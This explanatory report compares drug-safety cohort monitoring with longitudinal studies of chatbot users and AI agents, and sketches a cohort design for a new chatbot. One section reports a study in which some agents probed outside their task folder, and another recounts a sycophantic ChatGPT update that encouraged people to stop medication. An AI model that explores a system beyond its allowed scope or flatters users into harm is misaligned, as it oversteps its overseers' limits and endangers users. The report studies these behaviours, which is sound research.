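By then, researchers had tested the visual fields of people who had no complaints. Medsafe (1999) estimated that around 30% of users had a defect, and some studies found 50%. Most had noticed nothing, because they had lost the edges of their vision but could still see clearly straight ahead. The damage appeared to be wholly or partly permanent.

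Suppose 10,000 people take such a drug, 30% lose part of their visual field, and one in 1,000 users notices the loss. About 3,000 people are harmed, but only ten have a reason to see a doctor, so the English unit's green forms could have revealed at most ten cases. A form posted in the first year of treatment would also have reached the 22-year-old woman's GP about two years too early. To find the other cases, a programme would have to test every user's eyesight. The African malaria cohorts had the same problem with harms that show up only in blood tests.

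### Late and over budget in four African countries

Following thousands of people takes a lot of labour, and national centres in Africa underestimated how much. Researchers identified six centres that had used cohort event monitoring for malaria medicines and asked them about the experience. Five agreed to take part, and four replied, those in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Those four had run six programmes in total.

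All six programmes took longer than planned, because enrolment was slow and staff needed more time than expected to enter the data. All six also went over budget, by 11.1% to 63.2%.

All four centres had difficulty managing their data. WHO's method uses two forms per patient, so a cohort of 10,000 produces about 20,000 forms, and someone has to type in and code each one. A centre used to handling a few hundred voluntary reports a year would find this hard even with good software.

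The centres thought the main benefit was that the work helped build the skills of their own staff and of the participating clinics. They also found health workers generally willing to help. These are the centres' judgements of their own programmes, and the two that did not complete the survey may have had worse experiences. But the figures on cost and delay are credible, because the centres had little reason to exaggerate them. The researchers recommended cutting the workload, especially the data work, and making event monitoring part of the clinics' routine.

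Another way to save labour is to use places where researchers already keep track of the population. In 2006, Talisuna and colleagues proposed following a sample of young children and pregnant women in such places for one to three years, beginning at their first malaria treatment and checking on them for a month or two after each later one. The four-country study of dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine later used such areas. However, few parts of Africa have this kind of research infrastructure, and it also costs money.

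### Who pays, and can the results be independent?

The English programme depends on funding from the companies whose medicines it studies. A charity, the Drug Safety Research Trust, runs the DSRU. The trust's *Trustees' Report and Audited Financial Statements* (2020) names donations from pharmaceutical companies and other organisations as the main source of funding.

Elsewhere, governments and aid organisations have paid for more of the work. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* found that government bodies helped fund all four New Zealand studies it reviewed, and drug companies contributed to two. Of the 12 CEM studies, governments or non-governmental organisations paid for six and a company paid for one. The other five had no dedicated funding.

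A company that funds a study has an interest in a favourable result, so the English unit has several safeguards. All 26 English studies in the review had "unconditional" industry funding, meaning the money did not depend on the findings. The unit is a charity with its own trustees, who are experts in subjects such as drug regulation and medical statistics. It routinely sends its results to the British and European regulators and publishes them in journals. It also refuses to invest its reserves in pharmaceutical companies, so it does not profit when their shares rise.

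These measures make it difficult for a company to suppress a result. They have less effect on which medicines are studied, since a medicine may never be studied if its manufacturer doesn't want to pay. A unit that needs the next donation may also hesitate to design a study that could embarrass a regular donor, even if nobody asks it to hold back. The European requirement for risk management plans helps, because a company that must arrange a safety study has to pay somebody to do it.

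The review gave PEM and Modified PEM the highest average scores for quality of method, 10.3 and 10.5 out of 13. This suggests that industry money did not lead to careless work, although the scores do not show which questions the researchers left out.

Dependence on companies has also made the unit's income unstable. The trustees gave two reasons for lean years. Companies were launching fewer new drugs that GPs prescribe, and mergers had left fewer companies to ask for money. Figures in the Charity Commission's *The Drug Safety Research Trust* show how much its income has varied:

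| Year | Donations | Total income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £0.77 million | £1.40 million | £1.64 million |
| 2021 | £3.38 million | £4.03 million | £2.79 million |
| 2022 | £1.06 million | £1.91 million | £2.68 million |
| 2023 | £1.67 million | £2.32 million | £2.69 million |
| 2024 | £0.70 million | £1.17 million | £2.48 million |

The jump in 2021 probably reflects work on COVID-19 vaccines. In each of the other four years the trust spent more than it received. It can cover these losses with money it saved in better years. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of about £7.3 million, enough to cover losses like that year's £1.3 million for five to six years.

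The cost of one cohort is hard to work out from these accounts. Staff pay came to £1.07 million in 2020, about two-thirds of all spending. That year the unit completed one Modified PEM study, one vaccine safety study, one study of existing medical records and two reviews of published research. Its staff also taught, and the unit offered 22 training courses a year.

### The end of New Zealand's programme

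New Zealand's programme continued for nine years after the doctors' protest of 2004, but it became much smaller. Medsafe's *Prescriber Update* (2009) reports that by February 2009 the programme was monitoring only varenicline, a medicine that helps people stop smoking. Doctors were supposed to tell patients taking varenicline about the monitoring.

*An overview of pharmacoepidemiology in New Zealand* dates the closure to 2013 but gives no reason. The most likely reason is that government funding ended, since the programme relied on public money. The programme would have found it hard to replace that money with company donations on the scale the English programme received, because New Zealand is a small market.

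The programme was also starting to look old-fashioned. While pharmacists still filled in its forms by hand, the government was collecting electronic records of the prescriptions it subsidised, which researchers could link to hospital admissions and deaths. In one nationwide study, researchers used linked records, without needing to contact anyone's doctor, to show that people taking proton pump inhibitors, such as omeprazole, had a higher risk of sudden kidney inflammation.

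But linked records would not have revealed most of the programme's more unusual signals. A nosebleed or memory lapse seldom leads to a hospital admission or a new prescription, so it usually isn't recorded in a national database. According to the overview, few studies had checked how accurate and complete New Zealand's databases were. After the closure, the national centre kept running a separate intensive monitoring programme for vaccines.

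### Competition from existing health records

In 1998 the English unit described PEM as the only method in Britain that could monitor new drugs so comprehensively (*Post-marketing studies*). Databases of medical records have since become far larger. In the United States, the regulator's Sentinel system can analyse the records of up to 170 million patients from about 70 health systems.

Varenicline shows why such databases appeal to regulators. Small studies had suggested that it might cause heart problems and psychiatric symptoms, and the American regulator required its strongest warning. British researchers then used a large database of GP records to compare varenicline with other treatments for smokers, and did not find higher risks. They could not have made that comparison with a single cohort of varenicline users.

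European regulators now commission many studies of this kind, mostly through DARWIN EU, a network of health databases in different countries. EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making* reports that the agency assessed 108 research topics in the year to 7 February 2026. By then, 43 studies were complete and 45 were in progress, 49% more than a year earlier. By comparison, the English unit took nine years to do 31 PEM studies.

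Many of the European studies, though, measure how doctors use a medicine or how common a disease is, and do not look for new harms. Someone also has to choose the question before the analysis begins, which a green form did not require. Even with all those databases, the agency judged only 77% of the topics it assessed to be feasible.

Hospital medicines are also difficult for event monitoring. Many new medicines now reach patients first in hospitals, but only 20% of the studies in *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* took place there.

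### What is still running?

The English unit is still active and had 26 employees in 2024, but PEM is no longer its only business. In 2020 the trustees said they wanted to preserve Modified PEM. They had just obtained permission to use patient data without consent for the eleventh year running, and the NHS was still supplying prescription data. However, they also planned for the unit to continue with other methods if the data stopped.

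EMA's *Drug Safety Research Unit (DSRU)* (2021), a catalogue entry last updated in January 2026, lists safety studies in general practice and hospitals, studies of existing GP records, patient registries and reviews of published research among the unit's work. The list does not name PEM, although the safety studies in general practice could include it.

Japan's version ended in 2004, but Dutch researchers still use web questionnaires to follow people after vaccination, and the method has spread in poorer countries. The *Systematic Review of Active Safety Surveillance of Vaccines and Medicines* (2026) found 423 publications from 96 low- and middle-income countries, with the most from India (96), China (57) and Brazil (30). Half of the publications (211) were about vaccines. The review covers every kind of active surveillance, including registries of pregnant women and searches of old records,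 so most of the publications do not describe cohort event monitoring.

A supplement to the review, *Strengths and weaknesses of different surveillance*, lists 17 papers on cohort event monitoring, 12 of them from 2021 to 2023. It lists a large sample as a strength of nine of these papers and a high follow-up rate as a strength of nine. By contrast, it lists having too few patients as a weakness of 41 papers on other prospective cohorts.

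Ten of the 17 cohort event monitoring papers might have missed mild adverse events, according to the supplement. This was the papers' most common weakness, and a disappointing one for a method meant to record everything.

Technology has not yet solved the problems that the four African centres described. Only 127 of the 423 publications in the review reported using mobile technology to follow people, collect data online or receive reports. The review also found staff shortages, little use of standard definitions for adverse events and many systems that lacked the means to continue. Only 10% of the publications on vaccine surveillance described work in more than one country, which limits the chance of combining small cohorts to find a rare harm. Only 15% described a system flexible enough to take on a new vaccine, so most countries would probably have to rebuild much of their follow-up for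 the next one.

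## Has anyone followed a cohort of AI users or AI agents in this way?

Nobody appears to have enrolled people when they first used a newly released AI system and later asked what had happened to each of them. The study closest to this method, published in November 2026, followed 306 AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Other researchers have followed chatbot users for three weeks to a year, but most of these people had used chatbots before, and the researchers asked about outcomes they had chosen in advance.

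### A cohort made up of AI agents

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, based their design on long-running studies of human health, such as the Nurses' Health Study, which Colditz had earlier used to measure the link between smoking and stroke. They point out that reports of AI incidents, like voluntary reports about medicines, lack a denominator. Laboratory tests have a different weakness. If a tester tells an agent to be curious and it then explores, the test has measured how well the agent follows instructions rather than how curious it is.

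The unit of analysis in Jiang and Colditz's study is the individual agent. Several agents can run on the same language model, but each has its own record of work. The study used nine generally available models from five developers, chosen roughly according to how much people use each developer's models. Every agent started with no working history and could keep notes from one task to the next in a notebook.

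The study measured time in completed tasks, because a fast model may finish ten tasks in the time a slow one finishes two. All agents did the same data-analysis tasks in the same order, in a closed computer environment that automatically recorded every action.

In the first of two cohorts, the exposure was opening a file in the task folder that the task did not require, which Jiang and Colditz call curiosity. They told each agent which files it needed, but did not tell it to open or avoid the others. The outcome was "probing", or going beyond the task folder, for example by looking around the rest of the computer. Fixed rules identified both kinds of behaviour in the logs. A second language model also rated every task, and a human reviewer who checked 50 tasks agreed with the rules on all of them.

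The researchers treated each task as a separate period of risk, which ended when the agent first probed or finished the task. An agent's record would be censored, or cut short, only if something such as an outage prevented the agent from completing its planned tasks, and this never happened.

They also had to avoid immortal-time bias. An agent might work safely for 14 commands, open an unnecessary file on the 15th and finish the task without probing. Counting the whole task as "curious" would make curiosity look safer than it was, because it would include the 14 safe commands before the agent opened the file. Meanwhile, an agent that probed on its third command would have had almost no time to be curious first. The same bias can arise in drug studies that compare patients who collected a second prescription with those who did not, because a patient who died in the first week could not have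 collected one.

Jiang and Colditz therefore counted an agent as exposed only after it had opened an unnecessary file. If it had opened one in an earlier task but not yet in the current one, they put it in a separate category, like former smokers in a study of smoking.

### What the agents did

The 200 agents in the first cohort completed all 3,600 planned tasks. Curiosity occurred in 23% of tasks and probing in 18%. Once an agent had been curious in a task, its odds of probing were 1.96 times those of an agent that had never been curious (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got.

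If curiosity caused the probing, preventing the curiosity would have avoided about a quarter of the probing events (95% interval 5% to 38%). That is a big assumption, because something else, such as a note in an agent's own notebook, could have led the agent to explore both inside and outside the folder. In that case, locking the unnecessary files would have prevented little of the probing.

Probing was also limited to 72 of the 200 agents. They probed in 641 tasks, an average of about nine of the 18 tasks each agent had.

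In the second cohort, 106 agents completed 20 tasks each, and 30% of their answers were wrong or missing. Agents that had more often examined the data before choosing a method in earlier tasks were less likely to get the next answer wrong. Each standard deviation increase in this checking was associated with 0.82 times the odds of a wrong answer (95% interval 0.67 to 0.98). In 19% of pairs of agents that used the same model and did the same task, one was right and the other wrong.

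Jiang and Colditz also looked at how behaviour changed as agents worked through their tasks. In the first cohort, curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the other twelve, while probing stayed at 17 to 19%. In the second, checking fell from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of the last ten, but wrong answers became slightly less common. These trends are hard to interpret because every agent did the tasks in the same order. The agents may have changed with experience, or the later folders may have contained less tempting files and the later questions may have been easier.

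This study has several of the six features that define event monitoring. The researchers observed every agent from its first task, knew the denominator and used one set of rules to classify what happened. They lost no agents to follow-up, which no study of patients could expect. But they did not choose a newly released product, and they created their agents instead of finding them in use. They also scored only behaviours they had defined beforehand. The logs contain every action, so someone could search them for unexpected events.

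The most important difference from drug monitoring is that the study followed agents rather than the people who use them. Its logs can show that an agent left its folder, but not that a customer lost money or a patient received bad advice. Jiang and Colditz say their results show what the design can estimate, not how agents behave in real use. They suggest that similar methods could be used to follow agents after release, as drug regulators do with medicines.

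### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Researchers studying people have mostly asked whether chatbots affect loneliness, attachment and wellbeing. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a trial by MIT and OpenAI in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited American adults through an online research platform, asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation.

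People who used either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than those who used text, if they spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so the chatbot may not have caused these differences. Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change.

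This was not an inception cohort, because about half of the final participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, although 70% had never used its voice mode. The researchers also did not measure dependence until after a week of use, so they could not see any dependence that developed in the first few days.

The final analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39%. The study excluded anyone who missed three daily conversations in a row or answered a survey too late. This is like a drug study leaving out patients who stopped taking their tablets, some of whom may have stopped because the tablets made them ill.

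Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute kept far more of their participants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults, 89% of whom completed the study. The researchers altered the model Llama 3.1 to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendlier versions joked, expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

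The friendly versions were more engaging at first, but their advantage over the cold ones shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale to four. Even so, people who used the friendly versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one extra person would become more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less. They found no effect of friendliness on emotional or social health.

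This trial comes closest to following people from first use, because the researchers measured participants' wellbeing before any of them had used their version of the chatbot. But the altered chatbots were not available to the public, and a third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

A shorter trial suggests that a chatbot can also affect relationships between people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 participants, of sycophantic chatbots, which readily agree with the user. One of the studies lasted three weeks and used a representative American sample. By the end, users were nearly as likely to ask such a chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions.

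### Taking the chatbot away

The New Zealand reviewers learned a lot from what happened when a patient stopped a medicine. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that did something similar with chatbots. Between May and July 2026, the researchers asked 306 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 others to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

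The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by about 0.1 standard deviations. They also met more people in person, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

The results after people started using AI again are less clear. Two weeks later, the people who had stopped for longer were still less lonely than the others, although the loneliness should have returned if AI had caused it and the effect were quick. They said they were using AI less than the comparison group, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers about loneliness.

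Zhao and colleagues deliberately studied established users. Every participant had used ChatGPT for at least a month and for at least 15 minutes a day, so the study left out people who tried it and quickly gave up. Participants also had to be willing to stop using AI in exchange for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who depended on it most.

A fifth of the participants did not complete the survey at the end of the study. The share was 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group, perhaps because people in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6.

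### A year with Character.AI

The longest of these studies had no random assignment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and did so again about a year later. Users who remained more involved with the chatbots had lower wellbeing at the second survey, after adjustment for their wellbeing at the first. They also spent less time with other people.

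Zhang and colleagues suggest that time with chatbots may have replaced time with people. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so some users may already have been more isolated before they became so involved with the chatbots.

This was not an inception cohort either, because participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for over a year. The study therefore missed people who stopped using it early.

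Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. Much of the loss had nothing to do with chatbots, because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on the website used to recruit them. However, the people who returned had started with lower wellbeing and had used the chatbots less intensively than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for any they had not measured. They also kept in the study the 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots, whom a study of current users would have missed.

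Zhang and colleagues also did not know whether the company had changed its models during the study. A chatbot can change without a change of name, whereas a tablet usually stays the same throughout a drug study.

### What the studies recorded

| Study | Starting group | Followed from first use? | Main outcomes | Length | Followed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Colditz, first cohort | 200 agents | Yes | Probing | 18 tasks | 100% |
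| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 people | No | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | 4 weeks | 39% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people | Yes, of an altered model | Enjoyment, attachment, wellbeing | 4 weeks | 89% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 people | No | Loneliness, mood, wellbeing | 3 weeks, with a survey 2 weeks later | 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 people | No | Wellbeing, chatbot use | About a year | 37% |

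All the studies of people had a denominator and a central team that collected the answers in a standard way. But the researchers mainly compared average questionnaire scores, whereas event monitoring counts new events. None of the studies describes asking participants for every illness, accident, financial loss or other important event since they started. A loneliness scale would not show, for example, that a participant had lost a job because of a chatbot's mistake.

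The studies were also too small to find rare harms. About 1,800 people completed the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Even if none of them had suffered a particular severe harm, the risk of that harm could still be as high as one in 600 by the rule of three.

Some of these trials assign people at random, which makes the comparison between groups much fairer than in PEM. They are therefore better at answering a question that somebody has already thought of. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argued that understanding the risks of long, personal interactions with AI would require more longitudinal studies than researchers had then published, as well as monitoring after release. The trials and surveys from 2025 and 2026 have begun to provide those longitudinal studies.

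### Proposals borrowed from drug safety

Embi made the earliest of the main proposals in 2021, suggesting the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of medical algorithms, by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines. Balendran and colleagues developed the comparison in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024). They note that doctors widely prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, so drug safety specialists already have experience with products that are only partly understood.

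Balendran lists five practices that AI monitoring could adopt: evaluating systems after approval, reporting individual cases, using standard terms, judging whether the system caused an event, and telling doctors and patients about the risks. Using standard terms and judging cause closely resemble the work of the English and New Zealand centres. The list does not include enrolling people at first use or asking about every event, although a cohort could be one way to evaluate a system after approval.

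A later article, *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, describes more practically what such monitoring would require. Before a hospital starts using a system, someone should write down how well it performs, which changes should trigger an alert, who must respond, and when to withdraw the system.

Two broader proposals would cover AI outside medicine, but both depend largely on people choosing to report. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that people report problems they think an AI system has caused, and that an organisation combine the reports about that system, look for patterns and act on them. The proposal is based partly on VAERS, the American system for voluntary reports about vaccines. They know of no such scheme for AI in mainstream use.

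Dai and colleagues use an episode from April 2025 to show what users can notice. OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it had become too flattering and had encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The complaints spread quickly on social media because the problem affected many people and was easy to demonstrate. Reports of users who developed delusions over weeks of conversation did not draw as quick a public response. Voluntary reporting about medicines is also weak at detecting harms that develop slowly.

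Their proposal has some advantages over the existing studies of users. It concerns a named system, could run for as long as people use that system, and could accept reports from relatives, who might be the only people able to report that a user had died or become seriously ill. But, like other voluntary reports, the reports it collected would have no denominator. Dai and colleagues recognise that some groups may report more often than others and treat this as a question for research.

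The other proposal comes from a working group that advised California's governor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a government system for reporting adverse events. Developers could be required to report, while users would report voluntarily. Requiring developers to report would be stronger than a purely voluntary scheme, but they can report only the harms they know about. A developer may not learn that a user followed bad advice and ended up in hospital unless the user, a relative or a doctor tells someone.

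Bommasani and colleagues say the system could cost the government less because of its "passive nature", meaning that it mainly waits for others to send reports. They acknowledge evidence of under-reporting even where vaccine reports are compulsory. They think the system would complement rather than replace randomised trials and large studies.

They would start with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms, so that irrelevant reports do not hide the important ones, and revise the list as reports come in. WHO instead chose to start with a broad range of harms for malaria medicines. A narrow list is easier to manage, but users may have no reason to report a problem that is not on it.

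Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that user complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for AI in health. They want developers to monitor systems actively after release and, in the long term, to track users' health as well as the system's answers. One obstacle is that different organisations hold the data. A developer may know what a chatbot told a user about her chest pain, while only the hospital knows that she had a heart attack the next day.

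## How could the users of a newly released AI system be enrolled and followed?

An independent research centre could invite people to join a study as they sign up for a new chatbot, then ask them several times over the next year what had happened to them. Nobody appears to have done this. The design below is based on the English, New Zealand, WHO and Dutch medical programmes, and its numbers are assumptions unless they come from a named study. EU law does not require anyone to question users, so the study would need a willing developer or a new rule.

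### From sign-up to the first conversation

Suppose a self-employed plumber opens an account with a new general-purpose chatbot to get help with his invoices. Only the developer knows that he is a user, so the developer has to help the centre reach users, as the prescription office did in England. It shows an invitation to a random sample of people as they sign up. The invitation links to the centre's own website, where the plumber can read about the study and agree to take part.

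The developer also tells the centre how many people signed up and how many saw the invitation, by country and age group. Lareb, the Dutch centre, lacked such figures, so it could not tell how many patients had refused. Companies in other industries already share similar data. For example, card providers regularly send anonymised payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics (Stein and Dunlop, 2024, *Safe beyond sale*).

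The English unit enrolled the earliest users of each medicine. The earliest users of a chatbot are probably enthusiasts who already know how such systems go wrong, so the developer would spread the invitations over the first three months after release. The study would still miss people who use the chatbot without an account or through another company's app.

### What the centre asks, and when

Before his first conversation, the plumber answers questions about his age, work, health and finances, the other AI systems he uses, and why he signed up. People may turn to a chatbot because something has already gone wrong, such as a divorce or job loss, and the centre needs to know this. He also names a relative or friend the centre may contact if he stops answering.

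| Time | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Sign-up | Background, earlier use of AI, and all notable events in the past eight weeks |
| 2 weeks | Notable events, and whether he still uses the chatbot and why |
| 8 weeks | Notable events in the past eight weeks, in the same words as at sign-up |
| 6 and 12 months | Notable events since the last questionnaire, other AI systems used, and effects on other people |

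The most important question is an open one, which asks participants what important things have happened to them, good or bad, whether or not they think the chatbot played a part. The centre then lists a few reminders, such as illness, injury, work, money, legal trouble and relationships. It asks about the chatbot only after that, because participants who are already thinking about chatbot mistakes may leave out other events. The centre keeps sending questionnaires to people who stop using the chatbot, since some may have stopped because of a harm.

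Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the plumber that he does not need to register for a tax yet, and five months later the tax office fines him. He blames his own carelessness, so he would never report the chatbot. But he mentions the fine in the six-month questionnaire, just as a GP would have listed the imaginary woman's broken leg on a green form.

### Who judges the answers

Staff at the centre code each event using a dictionary of standard terms. Medical dictionaries are not designed for events such as tax fines, so the staff would probably have to write much of the dictionary themselves, as the New Zealand programme did. A panel that includes a doctor, a lawyer and a financial adviser then reviews the serious events.

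The panel can sometimes get better evidence than a drug reviewer can. If the plumber shares his conversation, the panel can read the advice he received. It can also put the same question to the same version of the chatbot a hundred times. This is like giving a patient the medicine again, but it puts nobody at risk. If the chatbot gives the wrong answer 12 times, it has probably misled other users too.

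Repeating the question works for a single piece of bad advice, as long as the developer keeps old versions of the system available. It helps little when a user gradually sees less of her friends, because no single conversation caused the change. For gradual harms like this, the centre has to compare rates.

The centre publishes its plan before enrolment begins and its results every six months. The developer sees each report 30 days before it is published and can point out errors, but cannot block it.

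### Replacing the doctor and the medical record

A chatbot has no prescriber, and nobody keeps a lifelong record of what happens to its users. The centre therefore relies on the users' own answers, the relatives they name and, with their consent, official death records.

These sources leave large gaps. A participant who is in hospital or prison may not answer, and a relative may not know that he has lost his savings. Death records don't show what the person had been discussing with a chatbot. People also forget, especially over six months, so the later questionnaires will probably miss many minor events.

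### When the developer changes the model

A developer may update a chatbot several times a year, so the centre needs a dated list of every change to the model, its standing instructions and its safety filters, including unannounced ones. The centre can then work out which version each participant was using at any time and calculate a separate event rate for each version. After a major release, it enrols a new cohort.

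The weakness is that each version gets only a small share of the data. Suppose 10,000 participants keep answering and the developer updates the model every six weeks. Each version then gets about 1,150 person-years of follow-up. If an event affects five in 1,000 people a year, the centre would expect about six cases per version, too few to compare one version with the next. A version that lasted a week, like the overly flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, would have about one case.

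Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that users also change, adapting their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model. If participants have more problems in their sixth month than in their first, the cause could be an update or a change in how they use the chatbot. People who join after the update help separate these explanations, because they are new to the chatbot but use the latest version. If they have the same problems, experience is a less likely cause.

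When a harm develops slowly, the centre may never know which version caused it. A user who is dependent on the chatbot by October may have started becoming dependent in June, two versions earlier. The study could still measure the effect of the chatbot as the developer ran it that year.

### Several systems, bystanders and employers

Many participants will use other chatbots during the study. The centre can ask which ones they used and for what, and separately analyse those who used only the new chatbot. But people who use a single chatbot may differ from those who use several, and few will remember which one they asked about a rash months earlier. In most cases, the study would measure what happens when people add a new chatbot to the AI systems they already use, not the effect of using AI at all.

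A chatbot can also harm people who have never used it. A participant might use it to write a cruel message to his former wife, or an employer might use it to reject a job applicant. The centre can ask participants about effects on others, and relatives they name can report problems themselves. Where an organisation uses the chatbot to make decisions, the centre can follow the people affected, such as everyone who applies for a job at a particular company, but only if someone has a list of them. The centre cannot follow a fraudster's victims this way, because he will not name them and nobody else can identify them in advance.

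When a hospital or a bank buys access for its staff, the developer may know the customer but not the individual users. The centre would have to recruit the organisation first and then a random sample of its staff, much as WHO recruited clinics before patients. Employers that have had problems with the system may refuse to take part. Staff may not admit mistakes if they think their manager will see the answers, so the centre should never give an employer individual replies.

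Colleagues also tend to have similar experiences, because they share the same training and rules. Fifty people from one bank therefore provide less information than fifty people from fifty banks. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people from each organisation, and ρ measures how alike colleagues are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 50 people from each organisation and an assumed ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so the centre needs about twice as many participants.

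### What to compare the users with

The cheapest comparison is between the eight weeks before sign-up and the eight weeks after it, similar to the one WHO preferred for malaria patients. But if many people sign up just after losing a job, their lives may improve over the next two months whatever the chatbot does, and that improvement could hide harm the chatbot causes.

Users of the previous version are a better comparison for some purposes, because both groups live through the same months and news stories. But people who move to a new version early may be heavier users, so the centre would face the same channelling that misled researchers about losartan. The developer may also withdraw the old version. And if both versions are equally harmful, the study will show no difference, as with the two arthritis painkillers in New Zealand.

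A staggered release can solve most of these problems, depending on who decides the order. If the developer starts with paying customers or with one country, the study is still observational, because these people may differ from those who wait. Of the three comparisons, only a randomised delay makes the study an experiment. The centre would give a random half of the participants access at once and the other half eight weeks later, so the two groups should differ only by chance in everything except access.

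The developer would have to delay the release only for participants who had agreed that they might have to wait. Developers already have a reason to release models in stages. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists gradually widening access on the basis of monitoring as an example of a safety measure.

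The experiment ends when the waiting group gets access, so it can detect only harms that appear within eight weeks. People in the waiting group may also use a rival chatbot. Suppose the new chatbot doubles the risk of some event from 0.5% to 1%, but half of the waiting group use a rival that is just as risky. The waiting group's overall rate would rise to 0.75%, and the centre would need about 21,800 people in each group to detect the difference, instead of 4,700.

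### How many people would have to join?

The table assumes that half of the people who enrol complete the follow-up. For the two comparisons, it also assumes that 0.5% of people would have the event without the new chatbot. The centre has an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

| Aim | Completed follow-ups | Enrolments |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of at least three cases of a recognisable harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 | 63,000 | 126,000 |
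| Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% | 4,700 in each group | 9,400 in each group |
| Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% | 86,000 in each group | 172,000 in each group |

A sensible first study might enrol 20,000 people and make half of them wait. If half of each group answered, the centre would have 5,000 people per group, just enough to detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1% in one kind of event. That kind would have to be chosen in advance, because comparing many kinds would produce false alarms.

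Such a study would be poor at finding rare harms, because even after the waiting group had access, the centre would have answers from only about 10,000 users.

Recruitment would be difficult but possible for a popular product. If 3.5% of people accepted the invitation, as in Lareb's duloxetine study, the developer would have to invite about 570,000 people to enrol 20,000, or 3.6 million to enrol 126,000.

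The larger study would also need staff to read the questionnaires. If 63,000 people completed all four follow-up questionnaires, the centre would have 252,000 to process. If half mentioned an event and each took five minutes to read and code, the work would take 10,500 hours, which is about a year's work for six full-time staff. A language model, preferably from a different developer than the system being studied, could do some of the coding, with people checking a sample.

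### Consent, privacy and children

Unlike the English unit, the chatbot study contacts users directly, so it can ask for their consent. It should ask separately about the questionnaires, the official records and the conversations, because a participant may be willing to report a fine but not to show anyone what she has told a chatbot about her marriage.

Asking for consent limits the study to volunteers. The developer can help measure the resulting bias by giving the centre anonymous totals for people who declined, such as how often they used the chatbot and how many soon stopped. If those who declined were twice as likely as volunteers to stop in the first week, the study would probably be missing unhappy users.

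The centre keeps the questionnaires and the developer keeps the conversations, with only a code linking the two, unless a participant agrees to share a conversation. Keeping them separate protects participants, since someone could use a record of a person's chats to harm them. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. The centre should therefore not give a government or the developer access to individual answers, though it may have to break confidentiality if someone's life is in danger.

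Children and teenagers need a separate study. Leaving them out would repeat the problem of the malaria cohorts that excluded pregnant women. Teenagers could join with a parent's permission and their own agreement, and answer questions that their parents cannot see. A trained person would need to respond quickly to any answer that mentioned self-harm. The study would still miss teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents, and those teenagers may be at greatest risk.

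### Keeping the centre independent

To avoid the English unit's dependence on company donations, a public body could collect a levy from all large AI developers and pass it to the centre. The public body would also choose which chatbots to study.

Money is part of the problem, but the developer also controls the sign-up page, the list of updates and the chatbot itself. It has to know which accounts must wait, so it could give participants a more careful version of the chatbot than everyone else. The centre could check for this by asking the same questions from ordinary accounts.

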